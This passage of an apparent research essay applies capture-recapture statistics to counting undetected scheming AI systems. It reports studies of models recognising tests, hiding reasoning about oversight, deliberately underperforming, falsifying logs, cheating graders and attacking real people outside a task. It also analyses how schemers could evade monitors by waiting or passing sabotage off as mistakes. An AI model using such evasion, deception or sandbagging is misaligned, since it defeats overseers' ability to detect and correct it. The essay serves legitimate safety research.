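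Agents can also misjudge a limit they are trying to stay under. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) simulates an online marketplace that forgives complaints about a seller up to a set rate. If 5 per cent of honest sales and 65 per cent of dishonest ones lead to complaints, and the marketplace tolerates a complaint rate of 8 per cent, a seller with perfect judgement could lie in 5 per cent of its sales without penalty. A language model told to use this strategy in the simulated marketplace went far over the limit, with a fabrication rate of 0.47 to 0.77, and its reputation collapsed. A monitor that catches such agents is sampling those that misjudge the limit, as the choice rule predicts.

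Higher stakes may also change how much an agent reveals. In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose memes to post in a simulated social media market. When the models risked elimination for missing a financial target, all ten chose harmful memes more often, by 15 percentage points on average, and nine became less likely to mention the harm in their written reasoning.

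GPT-5.1 chose harmful memes in 39 per cent of rounds without the threat and mentioned the harm every time. With the threat, it chose them in 61 per cent of rounds and mentioned the harm in 43 per cent of those rounds. A monitor that relied on such statements would flag 39 rounds in 100 without the threat and 26 with it, so its count would fall by a third while harmful choices rose by more than half. Sakib and colleagues identified these statements with a fixed word list and don't treat the drop as proof of what a model recognises. But three models mentioned harm more often when advising a client than when investing for themselves, although they also recommended harmful memes more often. An agent's own stake therefore seems to affect what it reports.

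In the same study, agents continued to choose harmful memes at a high rate after moderators removed one of their posts. Sakib and colleagues conclude that removal does not deter them, but differences between agents could produce the same pattern. Suppose half the agents choose harmful memes 80 per cent of the time and half do so 20 per cent of the time, regardless of removals, and moderators remove 30 per cent of harmful posts. The next choice would be harmful 68 per cent of the time after a removal and 47 per cent of the time after a round without one, because most removals affect the first group.

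### When a second monitor changes the first catch

Capture-recapture uses a second detector to test the first, but a strategic schemer may respond to the combined risk from both. Suppose two independent monitors each catch 6 per cent of attempts. Together they catch 11.6 per cent, above the 10 per cent cutoff. If schemers judge the risk accurately, 1,000 of them will act when there is one monitor, and it should catch 60. Once they learn of the second monitor, none will act and neither monitor will catch anyone.

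A developer could avoid this by keeping the second monitor secret or by running it on logs recorded before it existed. The two catches could then be independent among the schemers that had acted, but both would still miss those that had waited. In the two-detector formula, waiting creates a positive correlation because neither monitor can catch a schemer that does nothing.

Even without a strategic response, a large overlap can be misleading. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that its employees have independently flagged. Suppose the monitor flagged 200 true cases and employees flagged ten of the same cases. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate would be 200 × 10 / 10 = 200, which implies that the monitor missed no cases. GovAI argues that OpenAI's result is not very informative if employees notice only obvious cases, and a schemer trying to avoid detection has good reason not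 to be obvious.

Detectors must also record captures correctly. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* describes several weeks spent testing models for scheming. One detector produced a dramatic signal when there was nothing to find, and another gave no signal when a model responded openly to a harmful situation. The researchers discovered both errors only by reading the transcripts.

A schemer could exploit this uncertainty by making sabotage look like an ordinary mistake. Redwood Research asks whether one security flaw in every 3,000 lines of code is more than an aligned model would produce, and there may be no good way to tell. The effect on the estimate depends on which cases the reviewers dismiss as mistakes. The two monitors caught 40 and 30 schemers, with 12 in common. If reviewers independently dismissed a random half of each catch, the expected counts would be 20 and 15 with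 3 in common, and the estimate would still be 100. If they always dismissed the same skilful schemers, the estimate would exclude those schemers completely.

### Learning without being caught

The removal estimator allows caught schemers to change their behaviour, but strategic schemers could also learn from the capture of others.

Suppose there are 200 schemers, each with a probability p = 0.3 of being caught in a pass, and the first pass catches 60. The table shows how many the second pass should catch, depending on which schemers change their behaviour between passes.

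| After the first pass | New captures | Recaptures | Lincoln-Petersen estimate | Removal estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes | 42 | 18 | 200 | 200 |
| Only the caught halve their p | 42 | 9 | 340 | 200 |
| Only the never-caught halve their p | 21 | 18 | 130 | 92 |
| Everyone halves their p | 21 | 9 | 200 | 92 |
| Only the never-caught stop acting | 0 | 18 | 60 | 60 |
| Everyone stops acting | 0 | 0 | none | 60 |

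If all the never-caught schemers stop acting, the removal estimate is 60, as if the first pass had caught everybody. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate does better when everyone learns equally, because it allows p to differ between passes. But the analyst can't tell from the data whether everyone has learned equally. First captures of 60 and 21 with nine recaptures also fit a population of about 92 in which p was 0.65 and fell to 0.15 for schemers who had been caught. Equal learning would leave 119 schemers still uncaught, while the other explanation would leave 11.

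More passes wouldn't necessarily correct the error. If the never-caught schemers halve their p after every pass, the expected first captures over five passes are 60, 21, 9, 4 and 2. The monitor has then caught 96 schemers, and the removal estimate of the total is 97. Another 104 remain uncaught, and the monitor would catch only about two more however many passes it ran.

Animals and people can also learn this way, as cannabis growers may when a neighbour is arrested, but AI systems can pass lessons on faster. Copies of one model share the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If a developer trains the model on transcripts from a few caught copies and deploys the new version, every copy changes, including those that no monitor flagged. Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* notes that such training could reduce later attempts but also teach the model about the developer's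 countermeasures. Published accounts of caught systems could have a similar effect if they enter the training data of later models.

There is some evidence that news about one agent can affect another. Okamoto and colleagues told some of their purchasing agents that another agent had paid a fine or escaped an audit. This news was one of several pressures that produced large compliance failures across the 12 models. What schemers learn without being caught could therefore raise their catchability as well as lower it, for example if they hear mostly about attempts that succeeded. If catchability rises, the removal estimate would be too high, or infinite.

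### What repeated removal leaves behind

A population can become harder to catch even if none of its members learns anything. Suppose 500 schemers each have a 0.5 chance of being caught in each round, another 500 have a 0.02 chance, and a developer withdraws every one that its monitor catches. After three rounds, about 63 of the first group and 471 of the second remain. The hard-to-catch group has grown from 50 per cent of the population to about 88 per cent, and average catchability has fallen from 0.26 to 0.08.

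The developer would see the catch fall from 260 in the first round to 135 in the second and 72 in the third, with about 41 expected in the fourth. This would overstate the developer's progress, because the catch would have fallen by 84 per cent but the number of schemers by only 47 per cent. The removal estimate from the first two rounds is that there were originally about 540 schemers. After 467 withdrawals, that would leave about 73, but the true number left is 533.

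The same selection process left the warier possums behind in the New Zealand reserve. AI development could add a further step, because developers replace the systems they withdraw. If they used copies of the surviving schemers as replacements, the population would return to 1,000, with about 883 of them hard to catch. Using new systems that don't scheme would avoid this, but developers can't reliably choose such systems if their tests miss the hard-to-catch group.

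The AI research group EleutherAI has modelled a related process over many generations of AI systems. Its model divides the AI labour that builds new systems into cooperative and uncooperative work, and assumes that developers can fix only the misbehaviour they have observed. In the central estimate, the uncooperative share rises from 5 per cent, half of it observed, to about 25 per cent. Faster fixing lowers the final share, but even extremely fast fixing leaves about 8 per cent because the unobserved part remains unfixed.

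These percentages depend on rough guesses, and EleutherAI says that better evidence could easily overturn several of them. "Uncooperative" covers more than scheming. The model also treats all misbehaviour as if it helped to reproduce itself in later systems, which is not true today. If only a tenth of misbehaviour did so, the uncooperative share would be about 1.5 per cent.

The model's reason for caution about low counts depends less on the exact numbers. Every simulated future that goes well can be matched with one that goes badly, and observed misbehaviour in the two stays within two percentage points. EleutherAI writes that "a clean record never certifies safety". High observed rates are more informative, because if 20 per cent misbehaviour is observed, the true rate is at least 20 per cent.

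### Models, copies and episodes

All these estimates depend on what counts as one schemer. Suppose a developer uses a single model for 10,000 tasks, with a new copy for each task, and the model schemes in 5 per cent of them. One monitor catches 100 of these episodes, a second also catches 100, and 20 are caught by both. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate is 500 episodes, which is correct. But the number of schemers could also be one, if we count models, or 10,000, if we count every copy that shares the model's disposition to scheme.

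The best unit to count depends on what the developer wants to know. Episodes are useful for estimating how much harm has already happened, and an analyst can match them between two monitors that read the same logs. But an episode happens only once, so it can't go undetected on one occasion and happen again on the next. A schemer that is waiting produces no episodes, so even a perfect count would leave it out.

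Counting models avoids that problem but loses other information. EleutherAI measures cooperation by task because calling a model cooperative or uncooperative hides the difference between misbehaving in 5 per cent of tasks and misbehaving in all of them. Most statistical methods also need many individuals, and there are few distinct models. Counting copies gives a large sample, but copies of one model aren't independent, so 1,000 of them could contain little more information than one.

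Public reports of scheming show how hard it can be to count the same unit throughout. When Shaffer Shane and colleagues removed duplicates from their collection of posts, they merged reports that involved the same AI product and the same kind of action within 60 days if the wording was similar enough. They also checked 14 viral incidents by hand. This is a sensible way to avoid counting one incident twice, but it could also merge separate incidents, such as two copies of a model deleting two users' files in the same month. An analyst counting incidents should count both, while an analyst counting models should treat the second as a recapture. Several posts about one viral incident are not recaptures in either case, because they show only how widely the story spread.

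The analyst must also decide whether a system that has never acted belongs to the population. Redwood Research's *Training-time schemers vs behavioral schemers* distinguishes systems that scheme during training from those that eventually take substantial action to gain long-term power over their developers. A system can belong to either group without belonging to the other. If the analyst defines the population by future action, nobody can tell today which systems are in it.

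### What retraining does to a closed population

Retraining can break closure by removing a schemer's unwanted aims or by giving such aims to a system that had none. If retraining only teaches a schemer to hide, the schemer stays in the population but becomes harder to catch.

A cure and better hiding can produce the same counts. In the earlier example, 140 schemers were still uncaught after the first pass, and the second pass caught 21 of them because their catchability had halved. The second pass would also catch 21 if retraining had cured half of the 140 and left the others with p = 0.3. Better hiding leaves 119 schemers uncaught, while the cure leaves 49.

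Recapture also depends on how the developer responds to each capture. A filter that blocks a harmful output leaves the model unchanged, so the same schemer can be recaptured. Retraining changes the model, and it's unclear whether an analyst should give the new version the old mark. If the analyst counts it as a new individual, the recapture record restarts with each version.

EleutherAI assumes a major model release about every six months, and treats each as replacing about half of what shapes a model's behaviour in training. The five or more occasions that Otis and colleagues recommend would have to fit into the six months or so between releases, and each would still have to give every schemer a fresh chance to act.

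Keeping old models unchanged is one way to restore closure. EleutherAI proposes saving models with the tools and tasks they used, then retesting them with newer methods. A saved model can't have changed between tests, so any extra misbehaviour found must be due to the new test. EleutherAI finds some evidence of this in Anthropic's published documents about its models, where misbehaviour scores for the same model tend to rise with each newer audit. But the newer audits used different scenarios and AI judges, so part of the rise could come from harsher scoring.

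If repeated audits of a saved model stopped finding new misbehaviour, that would suggest they had found most of it, but the same thing would happen if the model recognised every audit and held back. EleutherAI acknowledges that a capable system might control what it reveals in this way, but thinks the balance would be difficult to maintain.

### Why some schemers would still act

Waiting is a good strategy only if the schemer will have a better opportunity later. *Can the AI afford to wait*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that it may not get one, because further training could change its goal or its developers could abandon the model for unrelated reasons. *Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning?* adds that a weak system can't rely on more capable successors to finish what it started, because they are unlikely to share its goals.

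To include this in the choice rule, suppose L is entirely the loss of future opportunities, and the schemer expects to be replaced or changed with probability r before it can use them. Its expected loss from capture is then (1 − r)L. With g = 1 and L = 9, the cutoff rises from 10 per cent to 18 per cent when r is 0.5, and to 53 per cent when r is 0.9. Fast turnover makes it harder to justify assuming a closed population, but it may also lead more schemers to risk being caught.

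*Preparing for a warning shot* likewise suggests that frequent retraining and replacement could lead to clumsy or partial attempts. Two commenters on *Can the AI afford to wait* disagree about how far this would go. One expects some systems to act too early and others to wait too long, because weak systems have had little pressure to reason well about their own goals. The other agrees that there will be reckless early attempts, but expects any system with more than about a 5 per cent chance of taking over to think quite rationally.

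If the second commenter is right, early attempts would show that scheming happens but would be a poor basis for estimating the number of capable schemers. Weak systems would have a high p and capable ones a p near zero, which is the elusive majority problem again if the capable ones are more numerous. If behaviour continues to vary among capable systems, some of them will be caught too, and a lower bound based on those captures will include at least part of the group that matters most.

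Large numbers of copies also make perfect concealment difficult. Suppose a model's policy is to wait, but each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misjudging its situation and acting anyway, and the monitor catches 30 per cent of attempts. Each copy's catchability is then only 0.0003. Over 10,000 tasks, however, about ten copies should act, and the monitor has a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one, which makes the model's catchability 0.95. A developer that counts models rather than copies could therefore detect even quite a careful schemer, if it traces the single capture back to the model.

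This depends on the error rate and on the copies erring independently. If the chance of an error is 1 in 100,000, the monitor has only a 3 per cent chance of catching the model in 10,000 tasks. If copies make the same judgement whenever they see similar evidence, the monitor may have little more chance of catching the model in 10,000 similar tasks than in one.

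## What tests and monitoring records show about AI systems

Researchers have measured some of these patterns in AI systems. Most of the data concern evaluation awareness, an AI system's judgment, right or wrong, that it is being tested. Data on how much detectors overlap are scarcer and come mostly from ordinary tasks rather than deception.

Evaluation awareness is distinct from scheming, since a model can remark that a scenario looks artificial and then do what it would have done anyway. This awareness still matters for counting schemers, because a model that holds back only when it recognises a test is harder to catch in tests than in ordinary use.

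### How often models recognise a test

The simplest measure is how often a model mentions a possible test in its written reasoning. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports this for the company's reasoning model o3 during a stage of training meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. The share of alignment tests in which o3 mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, while the share of ability tests in which it did so stayed at zero.

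These figures depend heavily on the scenario. In *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), a model raised the possibility of a test in 25 per cent of monitored sales tasks and 10 per cent of unmonitored ones. In a programming task the figures were 16 and 17 per cent, and in a third task the model did so once in 144 attempts. The researchers described earlier, whose two scheming detectors erred in opposite directions, found similar variation. When a memo told models that their actions would be logged and reviewed, they mentioned being evaluated in 60 to 87 per cent of runs. With an ordinary office memo, they did so in 0 to 40 per cent, based on only ten runs per model.

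Models may also change the words they use. As training went on, o3 increasingly used "watchers" or "scoreboard" for whatever was grading it, and OpenAI needed extensive manual review to notice. A detector that searched for a fixed list of phrases would have missed a growing share of these remarks.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes another method, which is to show a model the transcript of a task it has just finished and ask whether the transcript came from an evaluation. The study also uses transcripts from real use, to separate clues in the task from clues in the software environment. Some task clues may be unavoidable, because many risks arise only in high-stakes work that developers probably don't yet give to models. The tests for the most serious behaviour may therefore be the easiest to recognise.

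Anthropic also looks for test awareness inside the model. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores how strongly test awareness shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold in 43 per cent of transcripts. Three earlier models reached it in 36, 35 and 32 per cent. AISI found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The 43 and 96 per cent figures are compatible, since a model can consider the possibility without acting on it.

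Within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to recognizing them nearly as often as American models, as Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*. The true rates could be higher than any of these measures suggest, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists that possibility among its limitations.

### What recognition does to behaviour

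Anthropic's 43 per cent figure does not show whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. cheema criticises the company for publishing almost nothing on either question.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that included a closely related model. The models worked in an environment built to tempt them into taking a shortcut. Only some of the prompts began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

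| Model | Cheated without the sentence | Cheated with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

If ordinary use resembles the version without the sentence, a labelled test would find 93 per cent of the older model's cheating but only about a fifth of the newer model's. A developer using only the labelled test would see cheating fall by 87 per cent between the two models, although it fell by 40 per cent without the label. An adjustment worked out on Fable 5.1 would be useless for Fable 5.2, just as the 1977 skunk data were no guide to 1978.

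The experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment for this comparison, and peralice calls the results very tentative. They fit peralice's other observation that, across a wider set of such temptations, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30 per cent, yet the two models seemed to lie, overclaim and exploit weak grading about equally often.

Recognising a test doesn't always improve an AI system's behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how OpenAI's agents respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models did worse in the safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its success rate, but telling it the evaluation's purpose made a large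 difference. Correct and false descriptions of the purpose moved the rate in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

A model can recognise a test and still fail it, for example because it expects the test to reward following instructions when the right answer is to refuse. This could make counts from tests too high. The bias depends on what the model expects the testers to reward, which may differ between two tests of the same model.

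A model's belief that nothing is real can also serve as an excuse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 targeted real people outside its assigned task during a security evaluation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that these people were part of a simulation. In reconstructions of the incident, it frequently attacked even when, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Järviniemi's team advises evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An analyst who excluded these cases would discard real captures, although such an attack isn't necessarily scheming.

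### Training against covert behaviour

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published a study by Schoen and colleagues on training models not to act covertly. They used deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written principles before it acts. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a review of new research, reports that the training substantially reduced scheming behaviour but did not eliminate covert actions. It attributes part of the improvement to the models' awareness that they were being evaluated.

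The released version of o3 sometimes remarked that a scenario looked like an alignment test, and Schoen's team found that such remarks affected how often it misbehaved. Some of the fall in covert actions could therefore come from the model behaving differently when it thinks someone is checking.

OpenAI's later work on o3 shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. OpenAI compared a version from late in the ability training with the version it released after safety training. It uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the scenario's story. This is broader than evaluation awareness, since a model can wonder whether a hidden check exists without deciding that it is being tested.

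| Test | Metagaming, earlier version | Metagaming, released version | Misbehaviour, earlier version | Misbehaviour, released version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log to avoid a penalty | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Deliberately underperforming on a quiz | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

OpenAI says the apparent improvement in the first row has two possible explanations, and it is still working on a way to distinguish them. The model may have learned to act well for good reasons, or it may have learned to stop putting its thoughts about oversight into words. In the second case, it might still falsify logs whenever it believed nobody would check. Its written remarks about oversight would have been the best evidence against the first explanation, but they almost disappeared along with the misbehaviour.

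In the second test, the model learns that a high score will have an unwelcome consequence, such as blocking its deployment. Misbehaviour on this test rose about sixfold between the two versions, and talk of oversight rose less steeply. A developer would have concluded from the log test alone that safety training made o3 far less likely to be caught, and from the quiz alone the opposite.

The same disagreement arose in 2026 over models that were newer than Mythos 5 and behaved better in tests. Anthropic and AISI differ over whether the models behaved better because their training had improved or because they recognised the tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Their disagreement over real models resembles the earlier capture-recapture example, in which a cure and better hiding produced identical counts.

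Developers can add to the problem through how they use the misbehaviour they catch. OpenAI points out that developers turn misbehaviour caught in real use into new tests, then improve their models' scores on those tests. This process works only on what monitors have caught, so it could favour whatever they miss. OpenAI also warns that training a model directly against signs of metagaming may make it better at avoiding detection. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the properties that let monitors catch AI agents are weakening faster than AISI expected.

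### How much a clean test proves

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a test with no failures should change anyone's mind. Suppose a model produces a harmful output either once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000, and 520 prompts produce none. The chance of this clean result under the higher rate, divided by its chance under the lower rate, is

(0.999 / 0.9995)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.77

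Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now lower the probability of the higher one only slightly, from 50 to about 44 per cent. Common failures are much easier to rule out. If the rate is either 1 per cent or 0.5 per cent, 458 clean prompts reduce the odds on the higher rate tenfold.

The calculation treats the prompts as roughly independent trials, but a model that recognises tests can break this assumption. Kaur considers a model that adopts one strategy for the whole evaluation once it infers that it is being tested, which limits how much all the prompts together can reveal. Suppose a misaligned model has a 20 per cent chance of recognising a benchmark and behaving well throughout. A clean result can then reduce the odds of misalignment by at most a factor of five, however many prompts the benchmark has. Capture-recapture cannot correct for this, because a clean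 result contains no captures to analyse.

More realistic tests should help by being much harder for models to recognise. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* takes real conversations with identifying details removed, keeps the beginning of each fixed, and tests how a new model would behave from there. But ordinary conversations rarely give a model much to gain from deception, so a schemer waiting for a better opportunity would probably pass these tests even if it didn't recognise them.

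### When the monitor finds everything that people find

OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged everything employees had separately flagged, which looks like a recapture record. In March 2026, the company said the monitor was reviewing 99.9 per cent of the traffic from internal coding agents, including their reasoning and actions.

OpenAI did not estimate how many cases the monitor had missed. As in the earlier example, the Lincoln-Petersen formula would imply that it had missed none. The usual variance formula contains the factor (n₂ − m₂), which is zero when the overlap is complete, so the estimate would also appear perfectly certain. Both results would be the same with one employee report or a thousand.

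Even if employees reported a random sample of cases and the monitor had flagged every one of them, it could still have missed others. With ten reports, it could be missing up to 26 per cent of all cases at the 95 per cent confidence level. With 100 reports, the limit is about 3 per cent. If the monitor had flagged 200 true cases, the total could be as high as 270 with ten reports and 206 with 100.

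But employees probably don't report a random sample. GovAI objects that they may notice only the obvious cases, and the resulting bias can be far larger than the sampling error. Suppose there are 190 obvious cases, all of which the monitor catches, and 500 subtle ones, of which it catches ten. If employees report only obvious cases, the monitor will have caught every case they report, so the estimate will equal the 200 cases the monitor caught, although the true number is 690.

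OpenAI described the cases in its record as agents that were too eager to get around restrictions to finish a task, and said it had not yet detected any real scheming or sabotage. Both catches of schemers were therefore empty, and the formula becomes 0 × 0 / 0, which is undefined. The monitor also doesn't see a small part of the traffic, mostly from unusual or local set-ups, so any schemers there have no chance of being caught (p = 0). This gap is minor unless schemers would be more common there.

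A flag is also only the first step towards a confirmed case. GovAI notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag planted attacks, but not how many of those transcripts get through later filters to a human reviewer. Suppose the monitor flags 90 per cent of real attacks, the filters pass on 70 per cent of those, and reviewers escalate 80 per cent of what they see. The chance of confirming an attack is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 50 per cent. A developer that confirmed 50 attacks and corrected only for the monitor's published hit rate would estimate a total of 56, although the true number would be about 100. GovAI recommends that companies publish the figures for each step, along with the share of traffic they monitor.

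### A search that Anthropic had to repeat

Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search had missed a set of transcripts of runs with internet access. The company came across them while preparing material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

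Treating the first and last searches as two capture occasions gives an estimate of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4 incidents, which implies that the searches found every incident. This estimate has little meaning because the first search never covered the transcripts that held the fourth incident. The last search is more useful as a test on known cases. It found all four, but a search that misses half of all incidents would do that one time in 16. At the 95 per cent confidence level, its miss rate could be as high as 53 per cent.

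All four incidents also happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. They are therefore good evidence that the scan can find incidents of this kind, but weaker evidence that it can find others. The scan's first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 per cent, to Claude for closer review. An incident without any of those signs would not have reached that review.

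The large scan is still much better evidence than the original search. Unauthorised access leaves traces that a computer can look for, and Anthropic looked almost everywhere it could. Scheming may leave no comparable trace, so an equally large scan for scheming would justify less confidence.

### AI judges that make the same mistakes

Developers increasingly use AI models as monitors, so it matters whether different models miss different cases. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this on a language task unrelated to deception. Nine models from seven families judged whether the second sentence in a pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers on 1,000 pairs with the majority view of 100 human annotators.

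The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

By the same formula, however many judges with this correlation were added, the panel would be worth no more than about 2.6 independent judges. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Pairs that people also find hard explain only a small part of the shortfall in the panel's accuracy.

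Nobody has shown that monitors for deception have errors this strongly correlated, but if they did, population estimates would be substantially too low. Suppose there are 1,000 schemers and two monitors, each with the judges' average success rate of about 67.5 per cent and the same correlation. Each monitor catches 675 schemers, and about 541 are caught by both. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate is 675 × 675 / 541, or about 842. Together the monitors have caught 809, so an analyst would believe that 33 remain uncaught, when the true number is 191.

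Using all nine makes the record look even more complete. If the monitors caught schemers in the same pattern as the judges answered questions correctly, together they would catch 949 of the 1,000, most of them many times. Model M0 would then estimate a total of 949, implying that none were missed, because a schemer with an average chance of capture would almost never escape all nine monitors. No model in the panel would detect the other 51.

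Choosing different monitors can reduce this problem, but perhaps not by much, since Kohli's panel already included models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several others. OpenAI reviews its coding agents' work with more than one monitor, including older models. That is sensible, but the monitors' agreement would be weak evidence that the count was complete unless someone had first measured how often they miss the same planted cases.

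The miss rate also depends on what the monitors read. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three AI judges that assessed whether web agents had completed their tasks. The judges recognised 84 to 88 per cent of the successes on the shortest third of the transcripts, but 18 to 48 per cent on the longest. A hit rate measured on the short transcripts would not apply to the long ones, though length may not be the cause of the difference.

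Using planted examples of scheming to estimate the number of real schemers could give a figure that is too low. If a monitor catches 84 per cent of short planted cases but only 18 per cent of long real ones, it should catch 180 of 1,000 real schemers. Dividing 180 by the planted catch rate of 0.84 gives an estimate of 214.

Ameur and colleagues recommend having people check a random sample of transcripts, chosen with known probabilities, and using their findings to correct an AI judge's verdicts. In their simulations, a random check of 12 per cent of transcripts kept the average error in an agent's estimated success rate at about 0.02. Corrections that relied on separately labelled examples had errors of 0.08 to 0.19, depending on the number of examples. The method works whatever mistakes the judge makes, as long as the people label the transcripts correctly.

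That condition is reasonable for task success but much harder to meet for deception. Rare events are also easy to miss. If ten transcripts in 100,000 contain scheming, a random sample of 10,000 will include one of them on average and has about a one in three chance of including none.

### False alarms

So far the monitors' mistakes have been misses. False alarms can distort an estimate even more.

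Suppose several passes catch 50 schemers, of which 20 appear once, ten appear twice and the other 20 appear more often. Chao's formula estimates the total at 50 + 20² / (2 × 10) = 70. If a monitor also wrongly flags 20 honest agents once each, the record contains 70 agents, 40 of them caught once, and the estimate rises to 70 + 40² / (2 × 10) = 150. Of the 80 extra schemers in the estimate, 20 are the wrongly flagged agents, and the formula adds the other 60 because more single captures imply a larger hidden group. With these false positives, the estimate is no longer a lower bound on the number of schemers.

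In an extreme case, Chao's formula estimates the number of honest agents. Suppose none of 1,000 agents schemes, and a monitor has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly flagging each agent on each of five passes. It should flag about 48 agents once and one agent twice. From these counts, the exact version of the formula gives 1,000, which is correct as an estimate of how many agents the monitor can flag.

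This assumes that false alarms are random. Software faults often recur, and the researchers whose detectors erred in both directions had one that did. A scoring program checked a file that was still empty on the model's first turn and recorded a covert violation before the model had done anything. Of 712 affected runs, 676 were false positives. One model had appeared to scheme much more when it believed nobody was evaluating it, but this difference fell to zero once the researchers corrected the error. If a fault like this flagged the same 20 honest agents on every pass, it would raise the estimate in the example from 70 to 90, not to 150. The estimate would include fewer imaginary schemers than it would with random false alarms, but each would be more convincing because it would have a long record of recaptures.

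The other detector looked only for secret actions. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 learned of a plan to deploy a harmful successor. It acted secretly in 12 per cent of runs and objected openly in the other 88 per cent. The detector reported 12 per cent, which was about right as a count of covert acts but made the model look largely indifferent. Open objections don't belong in a count of schemers, so a detector broad enough to include them would produce false alarms.

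The researchers built a classifier to label each response as covert, open or absent, and checked it against 35 transcripts that a person had labelled. It made no errors, but only 20 of those transcripts contained nothing covert, and that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 14 per cent. Among 1,000 agents including ten schemers, that rate would produce about 138 false alarms, so validation that is good enough for comparing models can be far too weak for estimating the size of a rare population.

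Reading every flagged transcript should remove many false alarms, but it can also remove real cases. When peralice skimmed runs that a grader had flagged as cheating by Fable 5.2, the model's explanations made the flags look like bugs in the grader. Closer reading showed that Fable had misdescribed its solutions, giving numbers that differed from those in its code. Reviewers would dismiss the schemers with the most plausible excuses, and if they dismissed ten real ones from the 20 caught once in the first example, Chao's estimate would fall from 70 to 45.
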